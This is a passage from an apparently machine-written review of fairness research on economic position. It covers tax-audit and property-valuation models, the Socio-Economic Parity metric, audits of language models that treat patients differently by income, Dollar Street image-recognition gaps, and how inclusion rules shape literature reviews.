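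The agency also cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, and Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that more than 4,000 new hires in 2026 left the total mostly unchanged. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). With so few examiners, the simulation with a dollar budget probably reflects the agency's position better than the one with a fixed number of audits, though none of this shows that staff cuts have shifted audits towards the poor.

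### Property tax and the value of a home

Vertical equity also matters in property tax, where wealth takes the place of income. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. If a county values a $100,000 home at $115,000 and a $1 million home at $930,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays too large a share of the tax, a pattern economists call *regressive*.

Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, worked with the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They trained a valuation model on home sales and added a penalty for regressive errors. In one version, an error on a home counts for more the further its price is from the average:

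weight = 1 + *ρ* × (*y* − average *y*)²

Here *y* is the logarithm of the sale price, and *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the ratio of estimated value to sale price fell by about 8.8% for each doubling of a home's value; with a moderate penalty, it fell by about 4.5%. On held-out sales from 2025, the decline per doubling went from 10.3% to 6.2%.

Whether accuracy fell depends on how we measure it. The model explained slightly more of the variation in prices in both tests, rising from 89.3% to 89.7% in the first. But its typical percentage error, measured on the logarithm of price, grew by 3.1% in the first test and 1.7% in the second. At the strongest penalty, the average error rose from about $76,000 to $82,000 and the bias reversed, so that expensive homes were relatively overvalued.

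With the moderate penalty, the model still valued the cheapest thirtieth of homes at about one and a half times their sale prices. Part of that overvaluation is an artefact, since some homes are in the group only because they happened to sell for less than they were worth. Acevedo Villena and colleagues point out that sale price is not a protected attribute, but it functions as a sensitive attribute here because they compare the model's errors across it. The assessor's office has added another version of the penalty to its software as an option, but the study does not measure any effect on tax bills.

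Better data can have a similar effect without a constraint. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined 26 million home sales in 95% of US counties, nearly all of which had regressive valuations. They compared simple models that used three characteristics of a home with models that used more. The extra information made a statistically significant difference in 908 of 2,059 counties, and in 907 of those it improved both accuracy and fairness. With little information about a home, a model tends to produce an estimate near the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

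Smith and colleagues also added neighbourhood census data, including median income, to models based on counties' existing valuations. Accuracy and fairness both improved significantly in 229 of 1,619 counties, while nine counties showed a trade-off between them. On average, estimates fell in poorer neighbourhoods and rose in richer ones. Using income as an input therefore helped poorer areas, but neighbourhood averages do not show what happened to the poor households within them.

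More accurate valuations can make a property tax less fair. Owners can appeal against a valuation, and in Cook County the owners of the most expensive fifth of homes did so four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals mostly reduce the bills of richer people, so they can make the tax more regressive even when they correct real errors.

### Socio-Economic Parity

Roy and colleagues propose *Socio-Economic Parity*, a metric that includes economic position directly. It separates a privileged group from everyone else, then divides the rest into high and low effort. In their experiment on the Adult dataset, the privileged group is the top 5% by capital gain (profit from selling assets such as shares), and high effort means working more hours a week than the average for one's own sex.

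In simplified form, with *A* as sex and *z* as a weight of at least 1 for effort, the metric has three conditions:

1. P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*, not privileged) = P(*D* = 1), for women and for men
2. *z* × P(*D* = 1 | not privileged, high effort) ≥ P(*D* = 1 | not privileged, low effort)
3. P(*D* = 1 | privileged, *Y* = 0) ≤ *z* × P(*D* = 1 | not privileged, high effort, *Y* = 0)

The first condition gives women and men outside the privileged group the same chance of a favourable decision as the whole population. The second rewards effort. Some people receive a favourable decision although their true outcome is unfavourable, and the third condition stops the privileged from benefiting from these mistakes more than hard-working people outside the group. A stricter version applies all three conditions within each occupation.

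Roy and colleagues trained a model to satisfy the stricter version and compared it with their earlier model, which satisfied conditional demographic parity by occupation. As they intended, the share of hard-working women outside the top 5% with a favourable prediction rose, from 35% to 56%. Overall rates for the two sexes stayed fairly close, at 28% for men and 24% for women.

It did so partly by wrongly predicting a high income for 47% of the hard-working women outside the top 5% who did not have one. Roy and colleagues regard these predictions as positive action for a disadvantaged group. If the model were predicting repayment to decide on loans, these errors would be loans to people who default. Women in this hard-working group also became about twice as likely as men to receive a favourable prediction, although the rates had been almost equal before. A lender that did this would have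 to justify treating men and women who work the same hours differently.

The first condition is both stricter and weaker than it looks. If the other 95% of people have the same approval rate as the population as a whole, the privileged 5% must have that rate too, so the condition amounts to demographic parity between rich and poor. But the privileged group is so small that it barely affects the overall rate:

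overall rate − rate outside the top 5% = 5% × (rate in the top 5% − rate outside it)

In the conditional parity model, the two groups were about 65 percentage points apart, but the first condition would measure this gap as only about three points. A developer who tolerated a difference of three or four points could therefore leave almost the whole gap in place.

The weight *z* can also let the second condition hold when hard-working people do worse than the others. For example, with *z* at 1.5, the condition holds if 20% of hard-working people and 30% of the others receive a favourable decision. The formula that Roy and colleagues use in training avoids this because it uses the weights only to calculate an average.

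The larger difficulty is the dataset. The favourable outcome is only a prediction that someone has a high income, so nobody gains or loses anything by it. Privilege is measured by capital gains, which are themselves a form of income, so the model has to predict high incomes while ignoring one sign of them. About nine in ten people in the dataset have no recorded capital gain. A surgeon with a large salary and no investments would count as underprivileged, and because she works long hours, she would be among the people the metric is designed to help most.

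Working hours are a weak measure of effort too. A cleaner may want more shifts than her employer offers, and a parent may lack childcare. Comparing people with the average for their own sex allows for some of this, much as Roemer ranks people within their own type. In this dataset, women average about 36 hours a week and men about 42, so a woman who works 38 hours counts as high-effort and a man who works 40 does not. But this adjusts only for differences between the sexes, not for illness, caring duties or a shortage of local jobs.

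Roy and colleagues offer hours worked only as an example, accept that other settings need other measures, and say that the metric needs testing on more datasets. So far, their experiment shows that a developer can train a model to favour hard-working people who have no capital gains, but not that this makes any real decision fairer.

Fairness was easier to achieve in the property tax studies. A model that valued every home correctly would be perfectly fair by their standard, so reducing errors often reduces unfairness too. In the Adult dataset, however, predicting every income correctly would violate Socio-Economic Parity, because people with large capital gains tend to have high incomes. A better test of the metric would use an outcome distinct from income, such as loan repayment, and would report how many of the extra approvals ended in default.

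## Whether current AI models treat people differently by income

Some audits of current AI models leave income out. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding a patient's race or sex to prompts about 705 dental X-rays, and found small changes in the models' recommendations. Studies that do vary income or class usually find that the model's answers change, but not always to the disadvantage of poor people.

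### Medical recommendations

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, ran the best-known test, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases and repeated each with 32 patient backgrounds, without changing the clinical details. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, further tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

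The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. Mount Sinai reports the direction of this effect but not its size. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study's patterns held across all nine models and remained after a correction for testing many groups at once.

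Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients. An audit limited to race and sex would have found bias in these models but missed the gap in scans between rich and poor patients.

CT scans expose patients to radiation, so more scans are not always better care, and the models may have overtested the rich as well as undertested the poor. But the differences did not match what doctors would recommend, according to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from CODEX, UCSF's diagnostic research centre. Ability to pay is also a weak justification for the differences in emergency departments in the United States, where federal law requires hospitals to examine emergency patients whether or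 not they can pay.

### Newer models and other complaints

The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). GPT-5 recommended less advanced testing for several marginalised groups, and mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in every case. The abstract combines the testing results for marginalised groups, so it doesn't show whether the income gap grew or shrank.

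Two related studies give figures for low income. One of them, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), tested ten models on 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints and collected 136,000 answers. Labelling a patient as low-income raised the odds of a mental health recommendation by a factor of 1.49, compared with a version that did not describe the patient's background. That would turn a rate of 20% into about 27%. The factor was almost the same for unemployed patients (1.48) and Black transgender women (1.50), and somewhat higher for Black homeless patients (1.63). Poor people suffer more from depression and anxiety, so some of these recommendations might help, but they could also lead a doctor to treat a physical illness as a psychological one.

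Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 synthetic cases and collected 2.04 million answers. Here the low-income label raised recommendations for brain scans by 4.0 percentage points. Homelessness reduced mental health referrals by 7.7 points, whereas it had increased them for Black patients with stomach complaints.

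The result for scans may not contradict the one from Mount Sinai, because the comparisons differ. Tessler and colleagues compared low-income patients with patients whose background the prompt did not mention. If a high-income label raises scans by more than four points, rich patients would still get more scans than poor ones. Even so, a developer can't assume that a bias found for one complaint will have the same direction for another.

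### Ability to pay and access to care

A model that suggests a cheaper treatment to a poor patient may be helping her or denying her proper care, and the answer alone often doesn't show which. Cost matters most directly in insurance. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, had GPT-4o play an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 simulations. The patients had tongue cancer, and the model had to approve either a free flap, in which surgeons rebuild the tongue with tissue from the forearm, or a cheaper skin graft. These are the approval rates for the free flap among 30-year-olds, with women and men averaged where the prompt did not state socioeconomic status:

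| | Status not stated | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| Black | 33% | 57% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 36.5% | 34% | 38% |
| White | 57% | 24% | 39% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model favoured high-status patients, but their figures don't support this. Low-status patients did better in three of the four racial groups, and their average rate was slightly higher, at 41.5% compared with 38.75%. The rate for each combination of race and status comes from only 100 simulations, so gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

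Postal codes gave a clearer result. The model approved the free flap for 44% of patients from five rich areas of California and 36% of patients from five poor ones. But among the poor areas, the two in Los Angeles had approval rates of 46% and 64%, while the other three had rates between 17% and 28%. The model's explanations mentioned specialist care in Los Angeles and the lack of it in a rural area. Distance from a specialist hospital may therefore account for much of the apparent income effect. Distance is relevant because a free flap needs close monitoring after surgery, though an insurer could pay for the journey instead of refusing the operation.

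When the researchers added details of the tumour and stated that the free flap would give better results, the model approved it in 98–100% of cases for every combination of race and status. This suggests that the labels mattered mainly because the original prompt gave no medical reason to prefer either operation. Tessler and colleagues also found smaller differences when cases contained clearer diagnostic information. But the added details did not remove every gap in the insurance test, where approval was still only 60% for people who used illegal drugs.

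*Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from early 2026, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models wrote 560 care plans for a five-year-old boy with asthma. His name was either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, and his address was in either Palo Alto, a rich city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. With the Mississippi address, the plans used words about insurance, costs and financial help 2.40 times as often. For Liam, the share of plans that recommended a social worker or similar help also rose, from 28% with the Palo Alto address to 71% with the Indianola address.

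This difference is easy to defend. A family in Indianola may well need help with travel and bills, and the models did not offer the boy a worse hospital. Every plan named a recognised hospital, and the ranking of the first one named barely varied with his name or address. Liu and colleagues avoid calling the extra wording harmful. The effect of the boy's name is harder to defend. "DeShawn" raised the rate of financial words by a factor of 1.47, although a name does not show what a family can afford.

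A patient's ability to pay can't explain a change in diagnosis. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a test of three Chinese models that varied patients' income separately from their insurance, education, sex and ethnicity. These changes altered the rank of the correct diagnosis in the model's list in 11 of 19 cases each for Qwen and Baichuan, but in only five for Ernie. For Qwen, income contributed in eight cases and sex in nine. Education had the largest single effect. Qwen included the correct diagnosis of a panic attack in its top three for 98.3% of patients with little education, but for only 30.8% of highly educated patients.

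### Separating income from race

The extra financial wording for DeShawn suggests that models infer poverty from race. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar association when researchers asked models to state a person's socioeconomic status. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower-class" for 12% of Black people, 4% of white people and nobody from any other group. Models could also infer race from poverty, and respond to a patient labeled low-income as if the patient were Black.

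Some studies can't separate the effect of income from that of other attributes. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, gave six models two epilepsy cases and collected 480 answers. The models diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of high-status patients and 13% of low-status ones, and recommended the right change in treatment for 63% and 38%, respectively. But in the diagnosis case, the high-status patient was a male banker from Texas, and the low-status patient was an undocumented Mexican woman in dirty clothes. Sex, nationality, immigration status or hygiene could have caused the difference in diagnosis.

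The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in either case. It was right every time in the treatment case, but in the diagnosis case it always failed to give epilepsy as the main diagnosis for either patient. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant facts reduced the overall gaps to 27 and 8 points, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnoses worse for the low-status patient.

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had GPT-5's chat model choose which of two patients should get a scarce service. The prompt stated that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The researchers described patients by eight attributes, including race and occupation, in every possible combination. This let them use the model's 30,618 choices to estimate the effect of a patient's job while holding race fixed.

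A patient with a high-status job, such as a banker or surgeon, had a 30.5% chance of being selected over an otherwise similar patient in hourly or service work. An unbiased model would give 50%. A Black patient had a 66.3% chance of being selected over a white one. The effect of occupation was slightly larger than the gap between Black and white patients, and an audit by race, sex and age would have missed it. The occupation effect was strongest when the service was a financial support package from a hospital foundation. A banker's salary is arguably relevant to that decision, but high-status patients were also less likely to be selected in the other six scenarios, such as an earlier appointment with a specialist.

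The Mount Sinai result might lead us to expect the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5 had to choose between two people, which makes the inequality obvious, whereas the emergency cases described one patient at a time. Occupation also isn't the same as income, and the study mainly shows that the model penalised privilege.

To find out whether race stands in for income, a tester has to vary both and leave income out of some prompts. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 60% of white patients and 52% of Black patients when the prompt doesn't mention income. If that gap nearly disappears when the prompt gives every patient the same income, the model was probably using race as a clue to income. Likewise, if a gap between low-income and high-income patients disappears when the prompt states their race, the model was probably using income as a clue to race.

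The insurance figures allow the first of these checks, with status in place of income. White patients were 24 points ahead of Black patients when no status was stated and 5 points behind when low status was stated. That change fits the idea that GPT-4o had assumed Black patients were poor. But the idea doesn't explain why white patients were 33 points behind when high status was stated. The model's choices may have been erratic when it had no medical reason to prefer either operation.

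A test must also separate the effect of income from the effect of ability to pay. The prompt can state that insurance covers every option, and the tester can ask which treatment is medically best before asking which ones the patient can get. If income changes only the answer about access, the model may be giving useful advice. If income changes the answer about the best treatment, doctors need to judge whether it is evidence about the illness, since some diseases are more common among poor people.

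### Direct questions about class

Other researchers directly ask models to choose between social classes. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) put 240 questions to each of 13 models. One was whether an upper-class or a working-class person should get a client-facing job, based on first impressions of their clothing. Refusing or challenging the question counted as unbiased. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer (0.42%) and Mistral Small gave 81 (33.75%). GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were between 5% and 7%. Bias was most common in questions about lifestyle (25%) and almost absent in questions about crime (0.3%).

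A preference for either class counts as bias, so these rates do not show that the models favour the rich. The highest rate Kumar and colleagues report, 18.9% of answers, was for choices between upper-class and upper-middle-class people. The rate was only 10.6% for choices between upper-class and working-class people, which conflicts with their suggestion that bias is greatest between distant classes.

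A low score on such questions may reveal little about how a model treats people whose class it learns indirectly. The Anthropic models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave biased answers to fewer than 2% of the questions, mainly because they refused to choose. In the epilepsy study, where nobody asked it to compare classes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended the right treatment for the banker every time and for the unemployed woman only 20% of the time. The two patients differed in more than class, but the model treated them differently despite its tendency to refuse when asked to compare classes. Kumar and colleagues found that indirect signs of class, such as occupation or neighbourhood, could produce biased answers without triggering a refusal.

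*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that combine race with socioeconomic status, such as which of two people stole something. When the text gave too little information to decide, the models generally answered correctly that they could not tell. When the text did identify the person, the models were more accurate if the right answer matched a stereotype. The first result is reassuring, but the second is more worrying for decisions about real people, because a model usually has some evidence in those cases and may misread it when it contradicts the stereotype.

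### Photographs of rich and poor homes

Ability to pay is irrelevant to image recognition, because an object's correct label doesn't depend on its owner's income. Most tests of image models by income use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world that records each household's income. An early study, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), tested six recognition systems on photos from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Several systems labelled a bar of soap in Nepal as food.

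DeVries and colleagues blamed training images that came mostly from richer countries, and the use of English search terms to collect them. Income and country overlap in this dataset, much as income and race do in the medical tests, but the researchers found signs that income mattered separately from country.

More recent work shows that part of the gap comes from the test itself. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger version of Dollar Street, with 38,479 images, and found that about 38% of the labels did not match the object in the photo. One photo from a home in Malawi with an income of $84 a month is labelled "toothpaste" but shows charcoal, which the family uses to clean its teeth. A model that correctly recognised charcoal would get no credit. Replacing the labels with descriptions of what each object is for shrank the gap between high-income and low-income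 homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP, a widely used model from 2021 that matches images with text.

Wrong labels are only part of the explanation. Nwatu and colleagues also listed 100 objects that rarely appear in Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and found that only eight were among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard training dataset.

Better image models have not closed the gap either. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict which image models will perform best on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street photos. The models it ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but the gain was larger for photos from richer homes. The test covered households with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest homes in the 2019 study. CLIP and these image models work differently from the chatbots that people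 now ask about their photos. To learn whether those chatbots have the same problem, researchers would need to test them on Dollar Street with corrected labels and report the results by income.

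## How the definition decides which studies count as fairness research

A reviewer who counted only tests on attributes that US employment law protects would leave out the comparison of rich and poor emergency patients and all of the Dollar Street research. Without those papers, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that fairness researchers ignore poverty.

### From a definition to a conclusion

A reviewer of fairness research usually defines what counts as a sensitive attribute, then chooses search terms, decides which results to include, counts them and draws a conclusion. The definition affects every later step. A reviewer who thinks of fairness as a matter of race and sex will probably search for those words, and may miss a paper about household income that contains neither.

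Suppose the whole literature consists of six papers, each of which tests one attribute in one setting. Four reviewers apply different inclusion rules:

| Paper | Attribute is in US statutes | In US statutes, or property | Potential for discrimination | Paper calls it sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex in hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race in lending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public assistance in lending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
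| Income in hospital triage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode in insurance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spectacles in face images | No | No | No | Yes |
| Papers included | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Share on race or sex | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

The second reviewer reads "property" broadly enough to cover income. The share of papers on race or sex is half as large for the last reviewer as for the first, although both drew on the same literature. The first could report that race and sex dominate the field, and the last that most researchers study something else, and both reports would be accurate for the papers each reviewer counted.

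The share of studies on economic position changes less predictably. If public assistance and income count as economic, the four reviewers get 33%, 50%, 40% and 33%. If postcode counts too, the last two reviewers get 60% and 50%. Reviewers therefore have to decide how to classify a paper as well as whether to include it.

Reviewers also have to decide whether to count papers or tests. Suppose the hiring paper tests its method on five datasets and the other five papers use one each. Six of the ten tests then concern race or sex. Under the loosest rule, 33% of the papers but 60% of the tests concern race or sex.

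### A count of 280 dataset uses

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern looked for the attributes that fairness researchers neglect. They call an attribute protected if it is socially salient and appears in at least one of the eight bodies of law they compare. This definition includes property, social origin and public assistance but excludes veteran status, which some countries protect.

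The survey covered papers from fairness conferences, large machine learning conferences and related workshops between 2014 and June 2021. It included only papers that had a string such as "fair", "bias", "equal" or "discriminat" in the title and classified people using tabular data, which comes in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. This left 142 papers and 36 datasets. Counting each dataset once for every paper that used it gives 280 uses.

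None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion, although all eight bodies of law protect religion. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but no researcher used those variables to define groups. Socioeconomic variables were more common, yet researchers seldom treated them as sensitive. Missing data can therefore explain why nobody tested for fairness across religious groups, but it only partly explains why researchers neglected economic position.

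Simson and colleagues offer two explanations besides the popular association of wealth with merit. Household surveys measure poverty coarsely, and some developing countries have none. When researchers do have data on wealth, they often use it as the outcome to predict or as an ordinary input.

In a footnote, Simson and colleagues mention a few other attributes that researchers used but that none of the eight bodies of law lists: employment status, profession, neighbourhood, alcohol consumption and body mass index. Employment status and profession are common measures of socioeconomic status, so a reviewer with a broader definition would have found somewhat more research on economic position in the same papers.

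Their search would also have missed relevant work such as *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019), which compares image recognition in rich and poor homes. Its title contains none of the search strings, and it studies photographs rather than tabular data. The evidence that researchers neglect economic position is therefore strong for tabular classification but weaker for the whole field.

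To see whether habits had changed, Simson and colleagues looked at papers with "fair" in the title from two 2023 conferences, this time including papers that used any kind of data. They found isolated experiments on property, disability and sexual orientation, and none on religion.

Counts like these also include the papers' mistakes. Of 22 papers that used the German Credit dataset, ten reported extracting the applicants' sex, which the data does not reliably contain. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) still lists sex among the dataset's sensitive attributes. A reviewer who accepts such claims without checking them will overstate how often researchers have tested for sex discrimination in lending.

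### Income as the label in the Adult dataset

Adult Census Income accounted for 84 of the 280 uses, or 30%, more than any other dataset. It was still the most popular in the 2023 sample, at 20%. Its 48,842 records come from a 1994 US government survey.

Researchers still use the Adult dataset. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of reducing bias, half of them based on large language models. Its six tests paired Adult and two other datasets with sex, race or age. In the Adult tests, the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000, and the groups are women and men or people of different races.

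Because income is the outcome *Y*, researchers can't sensibly make it the sensitive attribute *A* as well. If *A* = 1 also means earning more than $50,000, then *A* and *Y* are the same variable, and demographic parity requires that

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1)

The model would have to predict a high income for low earners as often as for high earners, which would make its predictions worthless. Equal opportunity would not work either, because nobody in one group would have the favourable outcome, as with the fee waivers.

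The standard version of Adult also records only whether someone earned more than $50,000, so a researcher can't choose a lower threshold to study poverty. Education and occupation could serve as proxies for economic position, but like the capital gains in Socio-Economic Parity, they are closely related to the income the model predicts.

Folktables, a newer collection of US census data, avoids some of these problems because it includes actual incomes and offers other outcomes to predict, such as whether someone has moved house in the past year. It was already the second most used dataset in the 2023 sample, with ten uses to Adult's 13. But experiments on property were still rare in that sample, so better data had not yet done much to change which groups researchers compare.

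### Surveys of software and language research

Surveys of software research use looser definitions than Simson and colleagues do. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 papers on finding unfair behaviour in software. It uses "sensitive" and "protected" interchangeably for characteristics that need protection against unfairness, such as sex, race, age and physical ability. Elsewhere it adds occupation, which US employment law does not protect, so a paper on occupation would qualify for this survey but not for one based on that law.

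*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) lists socioeconomic status among the "most commonly considered" protected attributes, but in the 2022 survey *Software Fairness*, fewer than 2.5% of the works covered studied class. The 2022 figure is better evidence of what researchers had done up to then, because it comes from a count, whereas the 2025 statement is a list of examples. Both may be accurate, since many papers can mention an attribute in their introductions without using it in their experiments.

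Even a careful count involves judgement. To illustrate group fairness, *Software Fairness* compares how a program rates the emotion in sentences about mostly male occupations, such as farming, and mostly female ones, such as nursing. One reviewer might classify such a test under gender and another under occupation.

In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) give the fullest account of a search for research on class. They searched titles and abstracts in the main archive of language technology research for terms such as "social class", "caste", "income" and "blue collar". They also tried "occupation" and "education", but found that those papers were about gender bias or education itself. The search produced 78 papers, many of which mentioned class only in passing. Removing those left 21 papers in their table, although the abstract says 20.

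Four of the 21 papers concern technology for poorer countries or regions and do not directly model language. Three others include data on people's socioeconomic status but don't use it in the analysis. The rest relate language to economic position, for example by predicting the incomes of Twitter users. There, income is the outcome, as it is in the Adult dataset.

Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that researchers neglect socioeconomic status partly because it is harder to record. One question is usually enough for gender or race, but measuring socioeconomic status properly takes at least four, and people may find questions about their salary intrusive. One alternative is to ask people to place themselves on a ladder of social standing. *The AI Gap* (2025), a study of how people of different classes use language technology, did this with 1,000 participants and grouped the bottom three rungs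 as lower class, the next four as middle class and the top three as upper class.

Claims that nobody has studied a topic also depend on how the topic is defined. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier study had specifically addressed bias driven by socioeconomic status "in the context of achieving demographic fairness". But in 2022 Black and colleagues had trained tax audit models to satisfy demographic parity across income groups. The claim holds only if "demographic fairness" covers groups such as women and men but not income groups.

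### Education and health

Researchers in education have been fairly willing to add groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) accepts that the list of protected groups can change with the application. One study it describes tested software that detects students' emotions. The developers had trained the software mostly on urban students, but rural schools were likely to adopt it, so the researchers compared urban, suburban and rural students. Another study compared fast and slow learners because its software let students work at their own pace. In both studies, the researchers had a specific reason to think the software might fail one of the groups.

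Belitz (2023), in *Constructing categories*, likewise argues for moving beyond legally protected classes in this field. But Baker, in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, reports that the overwhelming majority of work on algorithmic bias in education concerns sex and a few racial and ethnic groups.

A reviewer can also hide an attribute by grouping it with others. *Potential Societal Biases of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (2023) has separate categories for race and religion, but puts socioeconomic status and disability together under "other societal biases". A total for that category can't show how many papers concern poor students.

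Health researchers often use a checklist called PROGRESS-Plus to review evidence on inequality. The letters stand for place of residence, race (with ethnicity, culture and language), occupation, gender or sex, religion, education, socioeconomic status and social capital. "Plus" covers other characteristics associated with discrimination, such as age and disability, and temporary circumstances, such as having just left hospital. The checklist is based on conditions associated with unequal health rather than on a statute, so several of its letters cover economic position.

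PROGRESS-Plus would cover the first five of the six papers in the invented example. Public assistance and income fall under socioeconomic status, and postcode under place of residence. Spectacles would qualify only if the reviewer treated poor eyesight as a disability. A fixed checklist also reveals gaps, because a reviewer who goes through every item has to record that a study did not report people's education or income.

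A study can name a protected attribute that its data rarely record. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) covers 7,166 requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance and treats socioeconomic status as a protected attribute. Most of the medical documents gave the patient's sex and age, but they rarely stated socioeconomic status. A reviewer who counts every attribute that researchers set out to test would include socioeconomic status here, but one who counts only well-supported comparisons might not.

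### How two benchmarks came to include economic position

Many tests of language models take their categories from existing benchmarks, so those categories partly determine what later researchers measure. Two popular benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, each cover nine kinds of bias, including bias based on socioeconomic status. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one about another group. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions about people from different groups.

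CrowS-Pairs (Nangia et al., 2020) describes its nine categories as a narrowed version of the list used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. But two of the nine, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, are not on the commission's list. BBQ (Parrish et al., 2021) similarly describes its targets as people in "protected classes".

The legal justification therefore does not work for economic position. BBQ has a better one, because it required published evidence that each stereotype exists. This is close to the view that researchers should add an attribute when there is evidence of mistreatment. The requirement justifies including, for example, a question about whether people assume a poor person is a thief, whatever the law says about income.

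### Hair colour, spectacles and handwritten digits

In research on methods, "sensitive attribute" sometimes means only the variable that the algorithm has to balance. Mondal and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiles in 202,599 photographs of celebrities and made gender and hair colour the sensitive attributes. Their method reduced the gap in predictions from about 20 percentage points to 0.4 for one attribute and 2.2 for the other, but accuracy fell from 86% to 59% in the first case and 72% in the second.

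Developers might accept such a loss to prevent serious discrimination. The loss is harder to justify for hair colour unless someone can explain who would be harmed. Hair colour can be a proxy for ethnicity, but a researcher with that concern would do better to say so and check how closely the two are related.

Moorthy, Saradhi and Prasad (2025), in *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering*, studied clustering, in which an algorithm sorts similar items into groups without being told what the groups are. Their measure of fairness for one cluster with two kinds of people is

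balance = the smaller number ÷ the larger number

A cluster with 30 people who wear glasses and 60 who do not has a balance of 0.5. For 12,995 face photographs, the researchers used glasses as the sensitive attribute, although the labels also included gender. For two collections of handwritten digits, they used the dataset each image came from as the attribute.

Nobody is better or worse off when an algorithm puts a picture of a seven in one cluster rather than another. These experiments can show that the algorithm balances two groups, which is useful to know before applying it to people, but they provide no evidence about discrimination. Glasses could be a reasonable subject for a fairness test in other settings, such as an airport where face recognition gates often rejected travellers who wear them.

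Moorthy and colleagues also ran experiments with gender, race and marital status, so even the reviewer with the strictest rule would include their paper. If she recorded it only as a fairness study, her count would also include the digits. Recording each attribute separately avoids this.

### Broad or narrow inclusion

The best argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one can miss the largest problem. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that socioeconomic bias was the dominant pattern when models advised on students, so a review that included only results on race and sex would have left out the main finding. The models associated low-income students with ambitious plans after school less often than affluent students, but treated first-generation and immigrant students slightly favourably.

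A broad rule also helps people notice a problem before the law covers it. Legislators considering a new ground of discrimination, as in Ireland, need evidence about people the law doesn't yet protect. If reviewers include only studies of protected attributes, legislators who rely on their reviews will find no such evidence and may conclude that the problem is small.

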